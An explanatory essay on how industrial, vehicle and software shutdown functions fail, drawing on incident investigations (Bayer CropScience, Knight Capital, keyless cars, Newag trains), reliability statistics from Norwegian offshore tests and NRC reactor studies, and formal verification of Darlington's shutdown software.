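These arguments support keeping a switch that cuts all the power, but they do not rule out a simple way to turn off only MCAS. If stopping a system has to remove a function people need, designers should test the substitute under the conditions in which people will use it. Turning the hand wheel on a parked 737 would not have shown how hard it was to move at 360 knots.

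## How documents and systems come apart

Some shutdown procedures are wrong when they are written, and others become wrong when someone alters the machine. Knowing which is more common would help a company decide where to look first. Widely quoted figures on this come from *Out of control* (2003), a booklet by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

### Thirty-four incidents

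HSE analysed 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. It described 12 in detail, according to the news item *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'*. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* adds that HSE summarised the other 22 by primary and secondary cause. For each incident, HSE identified the phase of the system's life in which the primary cause arose. In the table below, "commissioning" means the testing and handover before regular use. The incident counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the examples about the department store's escalator are invented.

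| Phase | Share | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 | Nobody states how quickly a full escalator must stop |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 | The controller ignores the red button while it is starting up |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 | The installer leaves one button unconnected |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 | Nobody replaces a worn brake lining |
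| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 | An electrician moves the supply to another breaker |

HSE concluded that about 60 percent of the control system failures it studied were built into the system before it started operating. HSE did not study manuals, but if designers overlook a hazard in the specification, manual writers will probably overlook it too, because both work from the same document. The manual and the system then match, so testing one against the other does not reveal the missed hazard.

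Thirty-four incidents are too few to give precise shares. Even if HSE had chosen them at random, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 61 percent. But it chose them as case studies to raise awareness of preventable failures, so it had a reason to prefer incidents with an obvious defect. The analysis also dates from the first edition of 1995, although HSE maintains that its lessons still apply.

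Naming one primary cause per incident also requires judgement. HSE inspector Steve Shaw told a conference about a different HSE study, which covered around 100 serious incidents. His first conclusion, as reported in Operations Engineer, was that there is always more than one cause.

Others have applied the figures too broadly. FMLink extends them to "all control system failures", and IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design*, a supplier's text, claims that 59 percent of the root causes of a future dangerous fault are already present when a plant first starts up. The study can't support such a prediction because it has no data on systems that did not fail. It does show that serious faults can enter at every phase.

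### Bayer CropScience: a new control system without the usual review

In August 2008 Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in Institute, West Virginia, after a long outage. While the unit was down, Bayer had installed a new computer control system and replaced the residue treater, a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel. The vessel used hot solvent to break down waste methomyl, a toxic pesticide ingredient. The reaction gives off heat, so the methomyl had to stay dilute.

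The written procedure required operators to put clean solvent in the vessel and heat it to a minimum temperature before adding any waste. If the vessel is too cold, methomyl can build up and then break down all at once. An interlock should have automatically kept waste out until the solvent was hot enough, but staff had bypassed it.

On the night of 28 August, operators fed the waste into the vessel before they had filled and heated it. Equipment problems earlier in the process had also left far more methomyl in the waste than usual. The reaction ran out of control, the gas overwhelmed the emergency vent, and the vessel exploded. Two employees who had gone to investigate the rising pressure died from their injuries, and the authorities advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

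The CSB's investigation report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), lists Bayer's failure to apply its standard pre-startup safety review to the new control system as one of the causes. In such a review, staff confirm that the equipment, procedures and training are ready before a new or altered plant starts. At Bayer, nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment, some valves were missing or in the wrong position, and the operators had too little training on the new system. A later CSB summary adds that nobody had reviewed and approved the unit's operating procedures before the startup. ISHN, a trade magazine, reports that the procedure was overly complex and that pressure to resume production had rushed the startup.

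An outdated document only partly explains the accident. The procedure included the instruction that would have prevented the explosion, and the operators did not follow it. But the procedure also relied on a working interlock and valves in the right places, and a pre-startup review could have found that neither condition held. EHS Today's *CSB* quotes the CSB's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, making a similar argument that a full equipment check and strict use of the startup procedures would have exposed several dangerous conditions.

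In *Bayer CropScience Pesticide Waste Tank Explosion*, the CSB recommended that Bayer revise its procedures to cover every operating mode, including normal and emergency shutdown. Revised instructions must then reach the people who need them, which Westinghouse's 1974 maintenance advice never did at Salem.

### A button that works differently at speed

An accurate, up-to-date instruction can still be useless because the people who need it have never read it. Few drivers read the manual before borrowing a car, and hardly any could look something up while the car is accelerating out of control.

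On 28 August 2009, a Lexus ES 350 crashed at very high speed near San Diego, California, killing four people. The driver, a California Highway Patrol officer of 19 years, had the car on loan. A floor mat of the wrong type had apparently trapped the accelerator pedal. The car had a start/stop button instead of an ignition key. The button stopped the engine at once when the car was stationary, but the driver had to hold it down for up to three seconds when the car was moving. The investigator from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, listed the button among the significant factors and noted that the dashboard had no instruction to hold it down.

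A crash in July 2007 gives more direct evidence about the button, because the driver survived to describe what he had done. His Toyota Camry sped up against his will and hit another car, killing the other driver. He had pressed the button several times without knowing that he needed to hold it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011) describes both crashes and quotes an explanation by NASA, which had studied Toyota's cars for the regulator. The designers added the delay so that nobody would switch off a moving car by accident. But in an emergency people fall back on habit and press the button briefly, which fails "no matter how many times the driver executes it in rapid succession".

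In 2011 NHTSA proposed a common standard. A driver would have to hold the button for half a second, whether or not the car was moving, and the engine would have to stop within one second of the first push. The Society of Automotive Engineers, whose committee included designers from car manufacturers, had recommended a hold of half a second to two seconds for a moving car. Either standard would have ruled out the three-second hold. NHTSA's would also have let drivers practise the emergency action every time they parked.

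The main objection is that a short hold gives less protection against accidental stops. A passenger who leans on the button for half a second on a motorway could cut the engine, and with it some of the power assistance for steering and braking. The evidence for the proposal was weaker than NHTSA normally uses. NHTSA relied largely on owners' complaints, most of which it had not investigated, and could not estimate how many crashes the standard would prevent. It argued that the change would cost little, since most manufacturers would need only new software, and that preventing one serious injury in three years would justify the expense. Production of keyless cars had grown from about 5,000 in model year 2002 to more than 1.2 million in model year 2008.

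NHTSA had not turned the half-second proposal into a rule by 2025. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019), it withdrew a separate 2012 proposal on the brake and the throttle. Congress has since ordered a different rule that would require keyless cars to switch themselves off after idling for a certain time. Senator Markey's office (2025) complained that NHTSA had not published a new proposal for this rule in the summer of 2025 as planned.

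The owners' complaints also show how manufacturers may use a manual as a defence. One Audi driver stopped at a library, pressed the button to switch off the car and got out with it still in "drive". The car rolled, dragged the driver across a kerb and stopped on their foot. According to the complaint, Audi's representative replied that the company published a book explaining the vehicle and that the accident was entirely the owner's fault. The driver could not have removed a traditional key without first putting the car in "park". The keyless system lacked this physical reminder, so drivers had to rely on the manual instead.

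### Knight Capital: a fix that spread the fault

Staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no written procedure for handling a serious malfunction when its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The company lost more than $460 million. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

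The software was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once they had filled the original order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

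In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but it reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check this work.

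When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer signaled it to stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Returning to the previous version is a common way to undo a bad software update, but that version still contained Power Peg and incoming orders still carried the flag, so all eight servers could now produce the fault that had begun on one.

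Disconnecting the whole router would have stopped the orders without anyone having to know the cause. But it would also have interrupted customers' legitimate trades, and the router normally handled at least one percent of US trading in listed shares. Staff therefore had a reason to hesitate, and they had no written guidance on when the damage outweighed the interruption. The SEC concluded that the technology staff should have had clear instructions on when to take a faulty system off the market. The firm was losing an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a ten-minute shutdown procedure would have saved most of the money. Documentation for many AI agents (AI models that act through software tools) has a similar gap.

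A written rule would also have needed a reliable signal to trigger it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, lagged when trading was heavy and could not block orders. Knight did have an automatic shutdown, but only for some of one trading group's strategies.

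The firm had reviewed its controls the year before, as a new SEC rule required. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the review could not reveal that a control was missing. The list was also incomplete, and reviewers spent considerable time correcting it before they could begin their evaluation.

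Knight had missed an earlier chance to notice the gap. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a test-data check to a checklist, but it did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

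### Functions that the manual leaves out

Software can also stop a machine in ways its owner does not know about. In 2022, several Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag would not move after the workshop SPS had serviced them. SPS, which had competed against Newag for the work, hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They extracted the trains' software and published their findings in December 2023.

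The researchers reported that the software contained conditions for locking the train. In one version, a train that stood still for long enough would not start again. Another version used satellite positioning to recognise the yards of competing workshops. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of buttons in the cab that released a lock. A mechanic who followed the maintenance manual exactly could therefore finish with a train that would not run, for a reason the manual did not explain.

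Newag denied building in any such locks. It called the accusations slander by a competitor and suggested that someone else had tampered with the software. It sued SPS and the researchers for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and the litigation was still pending at the end of 2024. The researchers were working for a company with a commercial interest in the result, so an independent examination of the code is desirable. Who wrote the locks is decisive for the courts, but it makes little difference to a railway that has to predict when its trains will stop, because the manual was wrong about the trains even if an outsider altered the software.

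In 2025, Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, checked two electric buses for hidden connections before anything had gone wrong. It tested them in an underground mine, where outside signals could not interfere with the measurements. Ruter found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could reach its bus, which was new, over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, did not have the equipment for remote updates.

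Yutong replied that it complied with the laws and standards of the countries where its buses run. It said it used the vehicle data only for maintenance and improvement, and stored the data encrypted in Germany. This reply is compatible with Ruter's findings, because Ruter reported what the connection made possible and did not accuse Yutong of misusing it. Remote updates can also improve safety, since a manufacturer can correct a fault in every bus without bringing each one to a workshop.

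Even if a manufacturer openly advertises such a connection, the drivers' instructions may not mention it, in which case they give an incomplete account of who can stop the bus. Ruter found the connection because it started with the bus rather than the manual. It also established that removing the SIM card would cut the bus off from the network, blocking outside commands but also updates.

### Managing change

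Process industries try to keep documents and equipment consistent through management of change, a procedure for assessing and approving an alteration before anyone makes it. In the United States, OSHA requires this of plants that handle large quantities of certain hazardous chemicals. The plant must record the technical reason for a change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The plant must inform and train the people affected before the altered process starts up. It must also update any operating procedures that the change affects.

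A plant that followed these steps would avoid many of the mismatches that alterations cause, but the procedure begins only when someone recognises that a change is taking place. OSHA's rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one, and people can disagree about what qualifies. Bayer's new vessel had pressure and temperature limits equivalent to the old one's but was made of stainless steel instead of carbon steel. When Knight's programmers moved the counter in 2005, they also disabled the stop in a function that nobody used, but they may have thought they were altering only the code around the counter.

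Temporary changes are easy to miss because a technician who bypasses an interlock for an hour may skip paperwork that seems to take longer than the job. The bypass can then stay in place after the shift ends. The problems the CSB found at Bayer included temporary changes that nobody had evaluated. A plant can reduce this risk by giving each bypass an expiry time and listing the bypass in the control room until someone removes it.

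When a manufacturer updates a bus's software over the mobile network, the operator's staff may not learn of the change in time to assess it, or at all. The operator can require notice in its contract or hold updates back until it has tested them, but holding them back leaves known faults uncorrected for longer.

Periodic reviews should catch unrecorded changes. Many companies review emergency procedures every year and ordinary operating procedures every three years. If an unrecorded change is equally likely at any time, a three-year cycle leaves the document wrong for a year and a half on average, even if the reviewer always notices the error. A reviewer who reads the procedure at a desk may well miss it, because the text still looks sensible after the system has changed.

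When the system is software, a program can check some of what is installed against what was approved. Such a check on all eight of Knight's servers would have found the missing update before trading began. For physical equipment, engineers can record which parts each instruction depends on, so that an order to move a breaker also brings up the isolation procedure that names it. These records take work to maintain and can also fall out of date. Repeating the shutdown test after a change is slower, but it does not depend on the records being correct.

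These measures will not reveal an error that was there from the start unless someone questions the original specification. In HSE's sample, later changes were the primary cause of only seven of the 34 incidents. A company could record every change perfectly and still have a shutdown procedure that accurately describes an inadequate design.

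## How often shutdown functions fail when needed

Accident reports show how a shutdown function can fail, but they give no failure rate because they don't count demands, the occasions on which the function had to act. Investigators may write hundreds of pages about a reactor that failed to trip, while a successful trip leaves little more than a log entry. Three failures in 300 demands would produce the same three accident reports as three failures in 300,000, although the failure rate would be a thousand times higher. This selection bias also affects HSE's 34 incidents.

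Accident records also omit some failures. Salem's first breaker failure would probably have been recorded as a successful trip if the breakers had not failed again three days later.

To estimate a rate, engineers need records that include the successes. Norway's offshore industry and the American nuclear industry both have such records.

### Valve tests off Norway

Companies that produce oil and gas off Norway regularly test their safety equipment and report the results to Havtil, the regulator that investigated the Eldfisk spill. Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), its latest annual report on offshore risk, lists the number of tests and failures for each type of equipment. The table shows the results for valves. The fourth column is total failures divided by total tests, and the fifth is the average of the individual facilities' failure shares.

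| Valve | Tests in 2025 | Failures | Share of all tests | Average across facilities | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riser valve, on a pipe between seabed and platform | 1,316 | 10 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Wing and master valves, on top of a well | 18,101 | 130 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Downhole valve, inside a well | 7,316 | 205 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| Blowdown valve, which releases pressure to the flare | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1% |
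| Relief valve, which opens if pressure gets too high | 5,028 | 111 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Blowout preventer, which seals a well during drilling | 2,915 | 16 | 0.5% | 0.6% | None |

The valves' failure rate ranged from one in 180 tests to one in 36, depending on the type. Whether a type meets the industry's norm can depend on whether the average gives equal weight to each test or to each facility. Riser valves meet the norm only when tests are weighted equally, and downhole valves only when facilities are.

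Results for a single facility are much less certain. Facilities that tested riser valves did so 19 times on average, so one failure would give a typical facility a failure rate of about 5 percent, well outside the norm. A year without failures is also weak evidence that the valves are reliable. If a facility's riser valves failed 5 percent of the time, the facility would have more than a one-in-three chance of passing all 19 tests.

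The failures also differ in seriousness, since a valve that closes with a small leak may still cut off most of a fire's fuel, while a valve stuck open cuts off none. Havtil distinguishes between valves that do not close and valves that close but leak. Seven of the ten riser valve failures occurred in closing tests and three in leak tests. Wing and master valves failed leak tests about three times as often as closing tests, according to averages in the English summary of the results (Havtil, 2026).

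Comparisons over time are difficult because companies change how often they test. Havtil points out that if valves break down at a steady rate, more frequent testing means a smaller share of tests will find a failure. The number of relief valve tests has roughly halved since 2016, which companies say is because they adjusted test intervals to each valve's history and importance. The share of tests that find a failure could therefore rise even if the valves were as reliable as before.

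These figures are for single devices in planned tests. In an emergency, a detector, the logic and a valve must all work, and staff have no chance to grease the valve beforehand, as they can before a planned test.

### 1,845 reactor trips without a complete failure

In *Reliability Study*, written for the NRC, Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) examined the protection systems of American Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995. They reviewed about 15,000 event records to find failures, then worked out the number of demands from the plants' trip histories and test schedules. They could not use the trip histories for many sensors, because the histories did not show which signals had been present during each trip.

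The reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips in those 12 years, and the protection system never failed completely. To estimate the probability of failure from a record with no complete failures, the engineers used a statistical method that in effect adds half a failure, which gives 0.5 ÷ 1,846, or about 0.00027 per demand. When they also counted 3,262 routine tests as demands, the estimate fell to about 0.0001. They believed that both figures were too high, because the system had faced too few demands to show how reliable it was.

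To get a more realistic estimate, they built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of part failures that would defeat the whole system. Using failure data for the individual parts, they calculated a failure probability of 0.000022 per demand, or one failure in about 45,000 demands. Experience can't confirm this figure directly, because at the rate of those 12 years, the industry would need almost three centuries to make that many trips. The figure's accuracy depends on the fault tree being complete.

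It also depends on several judgements:

- The study counted the system as failed if ten or more control rods did not go in fully. Earlier analyses had used limits as low as two or three.
- The two halves of the system each contained a circuit card that sent the trip signal to the breakers. Both cards failed together during maintenance in 1989, but the study left this event out of its main estimate because the reactor was shut down at the time and staff found the fault before restarting it.
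- The data begin in 1984, after the failures at Salem. The engineers acknowledged that Salem could count as a system failure, but the industry had since modified the breakers. Adding Salem's two failures to the 1,845 trips would give about one failure in 900 demands, although a fair count would also include the successful trips from earlier years.

Starting in 1984 is reasonable for estimating how well the modified breakers work. But an estimate for a new shutdown system, whose weaknesses nobody has yet discovered, should probably include Salem.

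The estimate of 0.000022 excludes operator intervention. If an operator can also trip the reactor manually, the probability falls to 0.0000055. The engineers assumed that operators would fail to trip it 1 time in 100 when the trip signals were visible in the control room, and half the time when most of the signals were missing.

In *Reliability Study* (1999), a companion study of General Electric reactors such as Browns Ferry, Eide, Beck and colleagues estimated the probability that the shutdown system fails on demand at 0.0000058, or about one failure in 170,000 demands. Flooded discharge pipes, which stopped the rods from inserting fully at Browns Ferry in 1980, accounted for less than 1 percent of this estimate. The backup scram valves may be important to the result, but the researchers had no failure data for them. They assumed that these valves failed about as often as the main ones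 and recommended checking that assumption.

### How long a fault stays hidden

An emergency valve may stay open for months. If its spring breaks during this time, the valve can no longer close, but production continues as usual and the fault stays hidden until a proof test or a real emergency.

Let λ be the average number of dangerous hidden faults per hour, and T the number of hours between proof tests. If λT is small, it is roughly the chance that the valve breaks at some point between two tests. The break is equally likely to come early or late, so on average the fault stays hidden for half the interval. The valve is therefore broken for a fraction λT/2 of the time. If emergencies come at random moments, this is also the probability that the valve will be broken when someone needs it:

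average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

The international standards for safety functions, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, recommend measuring performance by the average probability that a function fails when needed, according to *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes*. IEC 61508 divides this probability into four bands called safety integrity levels.

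| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The bands apply to functions needed no more than about once a year. For functions that act more often or all the time, the standard uses failures per hour. To earn a level, a function must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design and develop it, however low its probability of failure.

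A level applies to the whole shutdown function, so engineers have to add up the probabilities for its parts. Suppose the probability of failing when needed is 0.004 for the detector, 0.0005 for the logic and 0.0088 for the valve. Each part would fit level 2 or better, but the total is 0.0133, which is level 1. A supplier's certificate for the valve is therefore weak evidence of the level the whole installation will reach.

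The share of valves that fail a test is roughly λT, because the test comes at the end of the interval, when faults have had the most time to appear. The average share that is broken over the interval is half that. In the Norwegian figures, downhole valves failed 2.8 percent of their tests, so about 1.4 percent would be broken if an emergency happened at a random moment, provided the tests reveal every fault.

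### Imperfect tests and shared causes

For example, a single valve might develop 0.000002 dangerous hidden faults per hour, or about one every 57 years. With a perfect test every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failure on demand is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0088, which is in level 2 but close to the boundary with level 1.

Now suppose the test finds only 70 percent of the faults. The operators might close the valve only partway, for example, to avoid stopping production. This shows that the valve moves, but not that it can close fully or seal the pipe. The remaining 30 percent of faults stay hidden until an overhaul after 15 years:

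- Faults that the yearly test finds: 0.7 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.006
- Faults that wait for the overhaul: 0.3 × 0.000002 × 131,400 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.039

The total is about 0.046, which is level 1. The valve is the same, and staff have carried out every test on time, but it is about five times as likely to fail in an emergency. Even monthly tests would only lower the probability to about 0.040, because most of it comes from faults that the test cannot find. To lower it much further, the company would have to close the valve fully in some of the tests or bring the overhaul forward.

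Installing a second valve in the same pipe also improves reliability, because either valve can stop the flow. If the valves failed independently, with perfect yearly tests, the probability that both were broken would average (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001. This is higher than the square of λT/2 because both valves are most likely to be broken late in the interval between tests.

But a common cause, such as the wrong grease, can disable both valves. Suppose that 10 percent of the faults are of this kind:

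- Both valves fail separately: (0.9 × 0.01752)² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00008
- A shared cause disables both: 0.1 × 0.01752 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00088

The total is about 0.00096, and shared causes account for 0.00088 of it, or more than 90 percent. A third identical valve would not reduce the 0.00088 if the shared causes affected it too. A valve of a different design that another team maintains might reduce it.

| Arrangement, with yearly tests | Probability of failure on demand | Level |
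|---|---|---|
| One valve, perfect test | 0.0088 | 2 |
| One valve, test finds 70% of faults | 0.046 | 1 |
| Two valves, perfect test, no shared causes | 0.0001 | 3, nearly 4 |
| Two valves, perfect test, 10% shared causes | 0.00096 | 3, nearly 2 |

The two assumptions are known as proof test coverage and the beta factor, and the *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), a reference work on reliability data, includes both among its parameters. Both are hard to measure, because an imperfect test does not reveal the faults it misses and shared failures are rare. If the two valves must meet level 3, they could pass with an assumed 10 percent share of common causes and fail with 11 percent, and it would be hard to prove either figure wrong.

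For Westinghouse reactors, Eide and colleagues generally put the chance of a common-cause failure, in which one cause affects several parts, at only 0.2 to 4 percent of the chance that a single part fails. Yet such failures made up about 95 percent of the probability that the whole system would fail. For General Electric reactors, they made up practically all of it. In one 1984 case, an unsuitable material in the valve seats affected all the pilot valves that start a scram at one plant. Until 1969, people in the industry had estimated the chance of a failure to trip at less than one in a million per year because the systems had so many redundant parts. An advisory committee to the regulators then warned that common causes might make the systems less reliable than estimated.

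The formula also treats λ as constant, but valves wear out with age, and sooner if they are poorly maintained. Havtil reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on Norway's fixed platforms nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. An operator who calculated a valve's reliability when it was new should repeat the calculation with recent test results.

### What 300 clean tests prove

A company that claims its emergency stop fails in less than 1 percent of demands needs about 300 tests without a failure to support the claim at 95 percent confidence. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5 percent after 299 tests. If one test fails, the company needs about 475 tests in total.

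When no test fails, the upper limit on the failure probability is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Showing a rate below one failure in 1,000 demands, the threshold for level 3, therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and level 4 takes about 30,000. For the 1,845 reactor trips, the rule gives a limit of 0.0016. The NRC study's limit from the same trips was 0.001, because its statistical method starts from different assumptions.

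A company that tests one emergency stop every month would need 25 years to collect 300 results. Pressing the button 300 times in an afternoon would show only that the stop works when someone has just used it. Testing 300 identical stops once each would be quicker, but it would measure only how the average stop performs, and some sites in the Norwegian figures do much worse than the average.

The tests also have to resemble real demands. Stopping an empty escalator three hundred times provides little evidence about how a full one will stop. After any change to the system, the old results may no longer apply, which would be a particular problem for drills on an AI service whose software changes every few weeks.

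Running so many tests is impractical for many systems, so engineers must rely on data for the parts and a model of how they work together, as the NRC did. A smaller number of realistic tests is still useful, because a single failure can show that a model is too optimistic. If a shutdown function is supposed to fail once in 10,000 demands but fails during the first 20 tests, the most likely explanation is that the model is wrong.

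### Software and one failure in a billion hours

Software fails when the system meets circumstances that expose a mistake present from the start, rather than by breaking down as a valve does. Two identical computers running the same program share all of its mistakes, so practically 100 percent of software errors are common-cause errors. Repeating the same proof test every year reveals no more of them, because a program that passed last year will pass again. A hardware test may not run the faulty logic at all.

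Counting successes can still work if testers simulate many emergencies, chosen at random in proportion to how often they actually occur. With a suitable simulator, testers can feasibly run 3,000 emergency shutdowns. Knowing which emergencies to simulate is harder. Engineers simulating Chernobyl's emergency stop might well have left out the conditions that made it dangerous.

Much stricter targets are impractical to verify. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95 percent confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take 34 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined three other sources of evidence: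 the trend in failures as programmers correct mistakes, calculations from the structure of the system, and good engineering practice. They found that combining such evidence with tests can justify a stronger claim than tests alone, but not a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

Designers can try to avoid the problem by having separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, the two would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, objected that nobody can establish this independence by testing. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their programs may fail in the same situations. To show that joint failures are as rare as claimed, testers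 would have to run the pair for as long as a single program with the same reliability target.

Airliners controlled by software have flown for many years with few accidents caused by software. This record is good evidence about those aircraft, but it came after regulators had approved them and passengers had taken the risk, so it does not help a regulator who has to approve a new design.

Standards have not settled how to establish software reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly for safety integrity level 4, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. The paper also quotes aviation guidance that does not endorse methods for predicting a program's reliability from how it was developed, because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be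 placed".

Strigini (2025) asks in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* what regulators should do when a careful analysis may be wrong. He observes that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents often turn out to be wrong, and he does not attribute this to dishonesty. Even a slight doubt about an analysis matters. Suppose an analysis gives a rate of one failure in a billion hours, but there is a 1 percent chance that it overlooks something and the true rate is one in 100,000. The average rate is then about one in ten million hours (0.01 × 0.00001), a hundred times the rate in the analysis. Halving the chance of an oversight would almost halve this average, whereas refining the analysis to give one failure in ten billion hours would barely change it.

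## Checking shutdown logic against its specification

Successful tests alone cannot show that shutdown software almost never fails, so engineers also compare its logic with its specification, the written statement of what the logic must do. Unlike testing, this comparison can cover every case, including those nobody would think to try.

### A motor that restarts

Suppose a motor runs while its start selector is on and its stop button is out. According to the manual, after a stop the motor will not run until someone resets it and then restarts it by turning the selector from off to on. The selector and the button each have two positions, giving four states.

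| Selector | Stop button | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Out | Off |
| On | Out | Running |
| On | Pressed | Off |
| Off | Pressed | Off |

An operator turns the selector on, and the motor runs. It stops when she presses the stop button but starts again when she releases it, although nobody has reset it or touched the selector. The logic has no memory, so once the button is released, it runs the motor as if someone had just turned the selector on.

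A latch provides the memory. Pressing stop sets the latch, the motor runs only while the latch is clear, and a reset button clears it once the stop button is released. Releasing the stop button now leaves the motor off, which fixes the faulty sequence. But checking all the states reveals a second faulty sequence. If the selector is still on, pressing reset starts the motor, although according to the manual, restarting should also require a new start command. The programmer can fix this by making the controller ignore a reset unless the selector is off.

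With both changes, six states are possible:

| State | Selector | Stop button | Latch | Motor | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | Out | Clear | Off | B (selector on), D (stop) |
| B | On | Out | Clear | Running | A (selector off), C (stop) |
| C | On | Pressed | Set | Off | D (selector off), E (stop released) |
| D | Off | Pressed | Set | Off | C (selector on), F (stop released) |
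| E | On | Out | Set | Off | C (stop), F (selector off) |
| F | Off | Out | Set | Off | A (reset), D (stop), E (selector on) |

The motor runs only in state B, and the only way into B is to turn the selector on in state A. After a stop, the only way back to A is a reset in state F. The manual's rule therefore holds if people move one control at a time. It also holds if they move several at once, because the controller ignores any reset that arrives while the selector is on.

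The proof assumes that the latch keeps its setting through a power cut. If the latch might lose its setting, the programmer can have the controller set it every time the controller powers up.

### Searching every state by computer

Real shutdown logic has too many states to list by hand. A model checker is a program that tests whether a stated rule holds in every state a model of the system can reach. If the rule fails, the program prints a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that breaks the rule, like the one that restarted the motor.

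The main difficulty is the number of states, which can double with each added on-off signal. Some model checkers process large groups of states together. Others search only a limited number of steps, which is faster but proves less. The motor's first fault takes three steps to appear, so a search limited to two steps would have found no fault.

### Darlington: 24 binders of tables

At Darlington, a nuclear power station in Ontario, engineers checked the shutdown logic against its specification by hand. The station had two independent shutdown systems, the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to be based on software. Kelly, a retired engineer who took part, gives their size in the talk *Parnas Tables* as 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 lines of Pascal. When the regulator raised concerns in 1987, the owner, Ontario Hydro, had already written the software and tested it extensively. But many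 of the design documents did not exist, and there were no agreed criteria for accepting such software.

The regulator asked the computer scientist David Parnas for advice. *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, by Parnas, Asmis and Madey, outlines a systematic comparison of a program's behaviour with its engineering specification. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, by Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), describes how three teams did this at Darlington. One team wrote tables of what the systems should do, using the existing documents and the knowledge of reactor experts. Another derived tables from the code, expressing each subprogram's outputs directly in terms of its inputs. The third compared the two sets and examined whether each mathematical difference changed the behaviour.

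Each row of a table states a condition and its result. The conditions must cover every case without overlapping. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) gives an example from a later version of the software, in which operators use two buttons to request or cancel a particular trip setting.

| ON button | OFF button | Trip setting |
|---|---|---|
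| Not pressed | Not pressed | No change |
| Not pressed | Pressed | Cancelled |
| Pressed | Not pressed | Requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Requested |

A prose description could easily omit the last row, leaving the programmer to decide what happens when someone presses both buttons. A more detailed table also covers a stuck button, which counts as a request.

Kelly recalls working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year, with almost no software tools. One routine with 34 executable lines took up about 21 pages of tables, and the full set filled 24 binders. He estimates the cost at $18 million in one place and at more than $30 million in another. Ontario Hydro agreed reluctantly, partly because delay was so expensive. Kelly estimates that interest on the station cost about $1.8 million a day, so a ten-day delay would have cost as much as his lower estimate for the whole exercise.

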